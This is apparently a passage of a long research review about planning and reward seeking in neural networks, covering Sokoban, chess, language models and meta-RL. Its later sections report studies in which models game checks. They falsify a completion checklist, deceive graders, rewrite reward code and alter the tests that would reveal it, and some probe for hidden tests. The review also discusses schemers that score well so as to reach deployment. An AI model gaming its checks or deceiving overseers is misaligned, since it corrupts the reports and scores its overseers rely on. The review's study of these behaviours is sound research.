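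Bush and colleagues made such changes, known as *interventions*. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random numbers of similar overall size instead.

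| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way | With random numbers | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers renewed the "never" marks at every step, so it isn't surprising that the agent avoided the short route. Its completion of the long route is more telling, because they had marked only one square of it. After an intervention, the probes also decoded a different plan, which matched what the agent then did.

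Planning and its benefits also appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million transitions for the first 50 million. Extra thinking time reliably helped only the copies in which probes could read a plan well.

### How the network builds a route

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which a plan changed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the missing evidence by tracing the calculation through the weights of a similar network, trained on 10 × 10 boards.

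This network keeps 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like the board. The researchers identified 59 of them as *path channels*, which hold the plan. Most of these represent one direction of movement. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will move right.

The network builds a route in several steps, which overlap in time:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board switch on the path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
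2. Other weights extend each segment by a square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only where it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The weights that extend routes also carry these numbers back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative.
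4. Where two routes for the same box compete, each direction suppresses the others, and the one with the strongest activation wins.

The third step is a form of evaluation, since the network drops a route based on what lies at its end. The weights in the second step record where a push in each direction leads, so the agent learned part of a model of the game even though its training was "model-free".

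Several experiments support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights through which the directions suppress each other left both routes active. When the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the agent solved a level of 40 × 40 squares, far larger than any in its training.

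Reading the channels directly also worked better than using probes. Altering the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next action as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probe-based interventions. For box movement, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. The probes had given weight to channels that only correlated with the plan, so a weak result from a probe-based intervention doesn't rule out planning.

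This network's design suits the task unusually well because its activations have the same layout as the board and it repeats the same local calculation many times. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in an agent that plays Mini Pacman and in a Sokoban agent with a more common type of network. They leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

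The policy network of Leela Chess Zero is a stronger and more widely used system, although it plays much better with search than without. Unlike the Sokoban agent, the network learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version, so its training examples already reflected looking ahead. It could reproduce those results by looking ahead itself or by recognising patterns that usually go with good moves.

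In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues searched for look-ahead where it was most likely to occur. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information about h4 should affect its choice.

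They tested this with *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, for example one with a piece missing, then copied the activations for a single square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If this lowers the probability of the right move, that square held information the network needed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, to avoid features that simple heuristics would detect.

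In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the same player's next move after the first. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

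The researchers also traced part of the route this information takes to the first move. Leela's network is a transformer that treats each square of the board like a word in a sentence, and its *attention heads* copy information between squares. One head often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Cutting this connection, one of the head's 4,096 connections between squares, reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. It had a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. A probe could also predict the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

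These results apply to sharp tactical positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also tested only whether the network follows one line of play, not whether it compares several.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines and alternative ones. Probes detected some trace of the seventh move, the player's own fourth, but their accuracy at that distance was low. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also does so from the fifth and seventh. Its effect depends more on the pattern of captures than on how far ahead the move is, which suggests a reusable mechanism.

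To study the alternatives, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and the network gave each a probability of around one half. Patching the square where the third move of one line ends often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This is what we would expect if the network chooses by comparing where the lines lead. But Cruz cautions that the experiments can't settle whether the network truly plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. Evaluation is also easier to see in the Sokoban network, where researchers can watch a blocked route disappear.

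### Solutions that the network finds but doesn't play

Even a working look-ahead mechanism may not determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues examined the 8,648 puzzles that Leela's network solves at an intermediate layer but then gets wrong. They found these with a *logit lens*, which applies the network's output stage directly to an earlier layer's activations, skipping the later layers.

The look-ahead tests gave similar results on these puzzles, though with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solves. As before, cutting the connection that brings information back from the third move made the right move much less likely in many positions. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move was still the network's first choice just before the last stage of the final layer.

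Across its layers, the network shifts from favouring attacking moves to favouring safe ones. To test whether this shift causes the failures, the researchers *steered* the network. They calculated which change in its activations would make it give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations in its late layers the opposite way. The steered network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

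The same change raised the success rate on 10,000 general puzzles from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. But it also solved about a third of the puzzles for which no layer had previously found the answer. Puzzles often require a sacrifice, so a network that favours riskier moves will solve more of them whether or not it had already found the solution. The steering results alone therefore don't show that a preference for safe moves had suppressed an answer the network had already found in each case, but together with the look-ahead tests they make that explanation likely for many of the puzzles.

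Researchers could therefore identify a planning mechanism correctly and still mispredict the network's move.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Networks can do some tasks that seem to need an algorithm without learning one. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, complete short sums such as "226 − 68 =". It found that the models use what it calls a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm like the column-by-column subtraction a child might use.

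One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range slightly more likely. Other neurons respond to a pattern in one of the numbers, such as an even first number. No single rule is enough to produce an answer such as 158, but several rules together make it the most likely one. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, account for most of the model's arithmetic performance. Of these neurons, 91% matched a recognisable rule.

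They then switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The remaining rules still favoured the right answer, which kept accuracy from falling further. They also examined copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training, and found no sign that it had first used a different method. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

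Llama3-8B's mistakes also look like those of a collection of rules. More rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to the sums it got right, but their total support for the correct answer was slightly lower.

The experiments show that good results on a task with a well-known algorithm are poor evidence that a network uses that algorithm, and the same caution applies to planning. They don't show that language models can't carry out an algorithm, because they covered only sums that the models answered immediately, without written working. Llama3-8B also processes each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes column arithmetic awkward.

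### Planning the next words

Language models produce text one token at a time, but a good sentence may depend on a word that comes later. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first, *forward planning*, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second, *backward planning*, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to the later one.

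A simple case is "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them handled "a" well, since it is the more common article, but only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed. They broke the models' activations down into *features*, each of which ideally responds to a single concept, and found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, making them five times as strong made it much better at choosing "an", even in some of the smaller models.

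Longer plans were harder to find. As the models completed rhyming couplets, the researchers altered the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they normally produced the original rhyme about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it easier to reach, so the models showed forward planning without clear backward planning.

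Other studies have found more planning. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues showed in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme such as "rabbit" in advance and writes a line that leads up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering altered both forward and backward planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its steering method differed from Hanna and Ameisen's, which may explain some of the disagreement. All the openly available models in these studies are much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, so the finding that planning increases with size matters more than how little a 14-billion-parameter model plans.

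Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but do not test, a reason why reinforcement learning might encourage planning. In ordinary language-model training, the text supplies the correct next word even if the model would have chosen a wrong one, such as "a" instead of "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning it does, and it may lose reward as a result.

### Why a general agent must contain a model

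These experiments each concern particular networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that the choices of any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals are enough on their own to work out approximately how its environment responds to each action.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. At least two actions are available, and the probabilities of their outcomes don't change over time. The agent receives a goal as input and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a series of steps, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between several such series. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least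 (1 − δ) times the best achievable, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

The proof gives the agent carefully chosen either-or goals. Suppose a robot pushes a heavy door, which opens with an unknown probability p on each attempt. We offer it two ways to succeed. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most 6 times in ten attempts, or press a green button and have the door open more than 6 times. If p is 0.7, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than 6 times, so a perfect robot presses green. When we raise the threshold to 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most 7 times, so the robot presses red. We can infer from this switch that p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the range would be only about one percentage point wide.

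For imperfect agents, the theorem limits the error in the estimate P̂ of any true transition probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. With n = 1,001, it is within 0.024. Even an agent with a high failure rate must contain an accurate model if it meets the condition for deep enough goals. This does not apply to agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for such goals may contain no information about the transition probabilities.

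Real agents will rarely meet the condition for every goal. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the environment's transition probabilities from these agents with a low average error, and that error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random. For random choices, δ must be below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin between the red and green buttons would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle fewer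 kinds of goals than the original theorem required.

Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem proves a model exists in a general agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. In principle, an enormous table with the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, although looking up an entry involves no planning. The theorem also doesn't cover the Sokoban agent or Leela's network, since neither accepts arbitrary goals as input. To find out whether networks like these plan, researchers still have to examine the mechanism.

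### Planning without pursuing reward

Evidence that a network plans does not establish what objective its plans serve. The Sokoban agent lost 0.1 of reward for every step in training, so a planner that maximised reward would penalise each route for its length. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty in the path channels. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because, as the network extends both, the shorter one connects a box with a target first. The researchers exploited this mechanism to make the agent take the longer route.

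The network estimates future reward because its training method requires it to. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably gets this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate depends on a plan the network has already made, whereas a reward-maximising planner would use such estimates to choose between plans. The agent plans to get boxes onto targets, which also brought it reward in training. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. In principle that goal can differ from the training reward, though here the difference is harmless.

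Leela's network was trained even less directly on reward, since its policy learned to match the choices of a search and never received a reward for its own moves. Its look-ahead represents strong continuations, which its late preference for safe moves can override. Neither the look-ahead nor the preference needs to represent reward. The planning features in the Qwen-3 models likewise represent a word or a rhyme rather than reward.

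A revaluation test, like the one with the moved cheese, would be more direct. It wouldn't work on the Sokoban agent or Leela's network, because their input describes only the board and includes no information about rewards. An agent can respond to such information only if it receives its rewards as input or can read about how it is graded.

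## Networks that learn to pursue reward within an episode

Giving a network its own past rewards as input can change what it learns from model-free training. Gwern argued, against Turner, that even REINFORCE can produce a network that optimises reward, using a choice between two levers as an example.

### Swapping the payoffs

The first network in the example has no input, so its weights only set the probability of pulling each lever. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0, so training teaches the network to pull left. Someone then freezes the weights and swaps the payoffs, but the network keeps pulling left and gets no reward. Further training would correct this only slowly, because the network almost never pulls the right lever.

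The second network is recurrent and receives its last action and last reward as input. It was trained on many episodes in which the payoffs sometimes swapped. After a swap, it pulls the left lever a few more times without reward, then switches to the right one. Its weights are frozen, so only its activations have changed, and these carry a record of what happened earlier in the episode.

The number of failures the network should tolerate depends on how often each lever gives a reward and on the prior probability of a swap. Suppose the better lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and the worse one with probability 0.25. The left lever used to be better, and there is a 1% chance that someone has since swapped them. A failure on the left has a probability of 0.25 if left is still better and 0.75 if it is now worse. The odds that left is still better start at 99 to 1, and by Bayes'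 rule each failure divides them by 3.

| Failures in a row on the left | Probability that left is still better | Expected reward from left | Expected reward from right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 97% | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 29% | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The network should switch after the fifth failure. With payoff probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it should switch after the third, and with 0.6 and 0.4, after the twelfth. If there were a 1% chance of a swap before every pull, old evidence would count for less, and four failures would be enough with the original payoffs, even after a long run of rewards.

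A reward on the left multiplies the odds by 3 and so cancels one failure. A network could therefore choose correctly by counting failures minus rewards and switching levers when the count reaches five, without calculating an expected reward. Gwern noted that a one-line rule like this could replace the recurrent network. Switching at the correct moment shows that a network uses its rewards, but not whether it compares the levers by expected reward or follows a learned heuristic that gives the same answer.

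### Why model-free training produces this

Suppose each episode lasts 100 pulls, one lever gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and the better lever is chosen at random for each episode. A network that always pulls the left lever earns 50 rewards on average. One that remembers only the last pull, repeating its choice after a reward and switching levers otherwise, uses the better lever about three quarters of the time and earns about 62. A network with a longer memory can get closer to 75, the average for always pulling the better lever.

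The network therefore earns more reward as it gets better at remembering and using rewards, and the policy-gradient update strengthens this behaviour like any other that increases reward. If the left lever were better in every episode, the network could earn 75 by always pulling left, so training would not push it to develop a memory for rewards.

Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning*. A slow learning process changes the weights over many tasks, and a fast one runs in the activations during a single task. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising reward over several episodes of the same task encourages the network to explore early, because what it finds out helps it get more reward later.

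### Levers, mazes and a costly clue

Two groups demonstrated the effect with recurrent networks in 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave their network its last action and reward, the current state, and a signal marking the end of an episode. The network kept its activations between episodes of the same task and reset them for each new task. They trained it to maximise the total reward over all episodes of a task.

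On new sets of levers with random payoff probabilities, the network did about as well as methods people had designed for the problem. One of these, the Gittins index, is close to optimal and uses the true distribution the payoffs are drawn from.

| Levers | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
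| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The shortfall in the last row came from the training method. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched the index's score.

"RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning" describes a network trained to find a target in small mazes from images alone, with two attempts at each maze. In new mazes, its successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second. On the second attempt, it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

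Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a network on 20,000 episodes with two levers, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 more. Averaged over the best five of 100 training settings, the network beat two standard algorithms but did not beat the Gittins index. When they trained it without the reward input, it performed no better than chance.

Another of their tasks required the network to give up immediate reward for information. Of eleven levers, nine gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which lever gave 5. The network had five pulls. It learned to pull the eleventh lever first, for an average reward of 0.55, although an untested lever among the other ten would have given 1.4 on average. It then pulled the best lever four times, for an average total of 20.55. Searching among the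 other ten would have given an average total of 11. The first pull can't be explained by a habit of repeating whatever has just been rewarded, but it could come from a fixed routine of reading the clue and acting on it.

The learned strategies depended heavily on the training tasks. Networks trained on pairs of levers whose payoff probabilities always added up to 1 did worse when those probabilities were independent. They had learned to treat a failure on one lever as evidence that the other was more likely to pay off. A network can thus use reward skilfully within a familiar range of tasks without being a general reward maximiser.

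### The two-step task

With levers, the network never has to work out how an action leads to a reward. Neuroscientists use the *two-step task* to test whether people and animals work this out. In the version that Wang and colleagues used in 2016, choice A leads to room X 75% of the time and to room Y 25% of the time, while choice B does the reverse. In each episode, one room gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The room with the higher probability varies at random between episodes.

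A reward after an unusual transition distinguishes simple model-free learners from model-based ones. Suppose the agent chooses A, happens to land in Y and receives a reward. The model-free learner credits choice A and tends to repeat it. The model-based learner credits room Y and switches to B, which usually leads there. If the rooms were equally likely to be rich beforehand, the reward raises the chance that Y is the rich one to 90%, which makes the expected reward 0.66 for B and 0.34 for A.

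The network was trained by a model-free method, but with frozen weights it showed the model-based pattern. It tended to repeat a choice when a reward followed the usual transition and to switch when a reward followed the unusual one. Without the reward input, it again performed at chance.

This doesn't prove that the network looked ahead. The transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so the network could have learned the rule "after a reward in Y, choose B" during training. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network did something like this.

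Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues strengthened the evidence in a 2018 follow-up, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They proposed that dopamine trains the brain's prefrontal cortex the way model-free training shapes a recurrent network. In their version of the task, the payoffs also changed during an episode. They measured how rewards and transitions up to five trials back influenced each choice. All eight trained networks showed a pattern similar to that of rats, and the researchers argued that this rules out one model-free explanation. In the network they analysed further, the prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based learner (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a model-free learner.

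Another possibility is that the network infers which room is currently rich and has stored the best first choice for each case. This is harder to exclude because such a network could make the same choices as a planner. Either way, the network adjusts its behaviour to where reward has recently been, which the CoinRun agent could not do.

In another simulation, one of two targets gave a reward, and the targets occasionally switched roles. As soon as the network observed a change in one target's reward, it also updated its estimate for the other target, before trying that one. It therefore passed a kind of revaluation test, although reversals had been common in its training.

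Training doesn't always produce such a network. In a harder task, the network had to learn which of two unfamiliar pictures brought reward, then keep choosing that picture for the rest of a six-trial block. Only 14 of 50 training runs produced a network that could identify the rewarded picture after one trial.

### Language models that see their scores

A language model can receive its past rewards as text in its context, the material it reads before it answers. Researchers call it *in-context reinforcement learning* when the model improves from this record without any change to its weights. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested this on a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles. Before each attempt, it saw all its earlier ones, with the score it had given each step, and was told either to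 try something different or to build on its best attempts.

The model solved 90% of the puzzles. Independent attempts solved 49%, even though a program that could recognise a correct answer picked the best attempt. Performance fell when Song and colleagues set all the scores to 0, which suggests that the scores themselves helped.

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker effect. They had Qwen-3.5-9B solve programming problems and text-based science tasks repeatedly, with its earlier attempts and rewards in context. The model improved, but it improved almost as much when they reversed the rewards so that the worst attempts appeared best. Randomising the rewards or removing them also made little difference.

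They then gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts and changed only the rewards. The model did better with true rewards than with no examples, random rewards or reversed rewards in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and programming problem. In another 133, the examples helped, but true rewards did not beat both random and reversed rewards. This measure is strict, because a tie with either counted against the true rewards.

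The models seemed mostly to copy the attempts in their context. When ten earlier attempts were in context, the share of Qwen's answers that matched one of them rose from 16% to 34%. Giving every attempt a reward of 0 lowered the share only from about 31% to 27%. Rewards shifted the model's answers in the expected direction, but the order of the attempts had a much larger effect. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the share of answers that repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

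The two studies differ in models, tasks and instructions, so they don't directly contradict each other. Kwon and colleagues tested models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial ones, and they note that very large models may behave differently. But their results show that a model's improvement after seeing rewards is poor evidence that it learned from them, unless researchers also test it with false rewards.

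Their models were not specially trained to use rewards from context. Developers can train models to do this over several attempts at the same task, as with recurrent networks. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 11% on Sokoban, 14% on Minesweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site. *MAGE* (2026) describes a method that rewards only the final episode, so earlier episodes are useful mainly for what the agent learns from them. Its agents adapted to opponents they had not faced in training. Such methods directly reinforce the use of feedback, which makes reward-directed behaviour within a task more likely.

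### When the signal and the task disagree

Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the network could receive any signal closely correlated with reward, such as the taste of juice, instead of reward itself. They replaced the reward input with the reward prediction error, then altered this signal while the weights stayed frozen. Raising it when a lever gave no reward increased the network's preference for that lever.

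This resembles Turner's test, in which a reward optimiser chooses an empty box with a faulty sensor over real cheese. But the network had no other way to learn what the lever had yielded. A false signal would draw it to the lever whether it used the signal as evidence of the lever's yield or pursued the signal itself. A test can distinguish the two only if the agent has some other way of knowing that the signal is wrong.

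Language models often pursue reward within an episode, because they can read the task. In *COBALT* (2026), models wrote programs and received feedback from tests, some of which were incorrect. Even recent models often changed correct programs to satisfy the incorrect tests. The paper calls this in-context reward hacking, but a model might have trusted the tests as evidence of what the user wanted, as a programmer would if the instructions were ambiguous.

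McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, describe a case that is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. A model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research tasks appeared complete. In some runs, the researchers showed the model its reward after each low-reward attempt and asked it to reflect on how to improve. GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2% of the runs with reflection. The other three models almost never edited it in a single attempt, but with reflection the rate rose to as much as 97%. In a related task, a version of GPT-4o-mini that had already trained on easier tasks of this kind first reported honestly that the work was incomplete. After one reflection, it planned a deception and carried it out.

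Without further training, none of the models tested rewrote the program that calculated their reward. After the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on successful attempts found through reflection, it rewrote the program in rare cases in two of three training runs. It never did so after training on successful single attempts, though two of those three runs ended early.

Freezing a model's weights therefore doesn't prevent it from learning to game a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) lists changes to persistent prompts as one of three routes to this failure, along with changes to the weights and selection among outputs. However, the checklist experiment offered no honest way to earn a high reward, and the request to reflect directed the model towards earning one. A model that follows instructions might behave the same way as one that values reward, so the experiment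 doesn't show which kind of model this was.

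## Whether language models trained on reward come to seek it

By 2025, language models were gaming their tests so often that people asked Alex Turner whether reward was the optimisation target after all. Turner answered no in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He argued that a model can game a test without valuing reward. Researchers have since found ways to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its *grader*, the test, program or model that assigns the score.

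### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for two different things. One is *specification gaming*, in which a model earns a high score by an unintended solution. For example, a model asked for a program that passes certain tests might write the expected answers into the code. The other is trying to raise the reward number itself, for example by overwriting the function that calculates it. Turner argues that nearly all the reward hacking researchers have observed in language models is specification gaming, while the 2022 essay was about agents that value the reward signal.

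Gaming remained common in 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) says that in June METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Some of the model's submissions were designed to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. A cheating rate can't show why a model cheats, because a model that seeks reward and a model with a learned habit of taking shortcuts could have the same rate.

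A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Turner points out that a model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating the way AI systems talk in the text it learned from. It might also want reward as a means to some other goal, or for its own sake. Only the last possibility contradicts the 2022 essay.

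Turner nevertheless considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, partly because a language model has already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it. The model has also read many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward above all else, and it may imitate them once it sees itself as a clever AI. Turner also now thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

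Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimiser by itself. The first of two formal predictions would fail if someone published a credible result about a system that meets three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal without the completed task over the completed task without the higher signal. It does this more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
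- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of maximising it.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution to the task is not enough.

The second prediction would fail only if the first failed and there were also evidence that stories about AI did not cause the result. For example, the result might recur in a model that had not been trained on any text about AI, or persist in a model trained on such text after the stereotype was removed.

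The third condition is stricter than Turner's 2022 definition, which only requires a reward optimiser to prefer getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. An agent that submitted blank answers whenever it knew the grader would accept them could fit Turner's definition, but it probably wouldn't meet the third condition, because it wouldn't be tampering with the reward signal.

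Some readers doubted that the distinction matters much in practice. One described OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as wanting, in a weak sense, to "solve the task", even by methods that training had never rewarded. This reader thought that o3's idea of solving the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intend. Another asked how anyone's plans should change if an AI would also overwrite the number that records its reward, since it would rarely get the chance. A third replied that developers who were sure they had a true reward optimiser would worry less about which goal training had produced and more about protecting the reward function.

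### Different motives with the same score

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the *behavioural selection model* as a way to think about this question. It describes training as a causal chain in which a motive leads to actions, the actions earn reward, and the reward determines whether training strengthens the motive. The motives most likely to survive training, and so to influence the language model after release, are those whose actions do most to get them selected.

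Very different motives can do equally well by this standard. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups these motives into three families, and reward-seekers are the best-known example of the first.

| Motive | What the model aims for | Why it scores well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward in the current episode | It does whatever the grader rewards |
| Scheming | A long-term goal, such as gaining power later | A high score helps it reach deployment with its goal intact |
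| A mixture of narrower motives | Things that usually led to reward, such as passing visible tests or pleasing the user | The mixture fits the situations that occur in training |

Suppose a programming task comes with a faulty test that expects the wrong answer. A reward-seeker will give the wrong answer because the test decides its reward. A schemer will give it to avoid retraining, and a model with narrower motives will give it because it likes to see tests pass. All three get full marks, so a developer who looks only at the score can't tell them apart.

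Redwood Research suggests that training has more occasions to strengthen reward-seeking or scheming than to strengthen a narrow habit, because each provides a single goal that works everywhere. It adds that a schemer also needs a step of reasoning that connects reward to its real goal. If this step never changes what the model does in training, it may disappear and leave a model that simply seeks reward.

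A reward-seeking model might care about the reward for the whole episode, or only about the return that follows its current action. When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the two are equal, so both models behave identically. These arguments give reasons to take each motive seriously, but little basis for assigning probabilities. They also leave out the possibility that an AI reflects on its motives and changes them.

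### Models that could rewrite their reward

The most direct test is to give a model access to the code that calculates its reward. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They first trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, in ways ranging from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. Then they gave it a new kind of task, in which it could edit its own reward function.

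The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those trials (8 according to Turner's essay), it also altered tests that would have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never changed the reward function in 100,000 trials.

Turner counts the result as support, and a model that reliably preferred reward and understood what the code did would have used the opportunity far more often. But training on milder gaming did raise the rate of tampering above zero. In the later checklist experiments by McKee-Reid and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini similarly rewrote its reward program only after further training on successful gaming. Both results concern only tampering, so a model that chose each answer by the reward it expected but never touched the reward code would pass the test. Turner acknowledges that there was no good evidence about such models.

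### Reasoning about grading in o3

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports such evidence from the written reasoning of o3. It examines *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that are not part of the situation described in the prompt. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

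Metagaming became more common as training went on, both in tests of alignment and in difficult engineering tasks. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model specifically suspected that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such tests. In a task about falsifying records, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't mentioning graders more often just because it was writing more. It also searched its working environment more often for a grader that it assumed was there.

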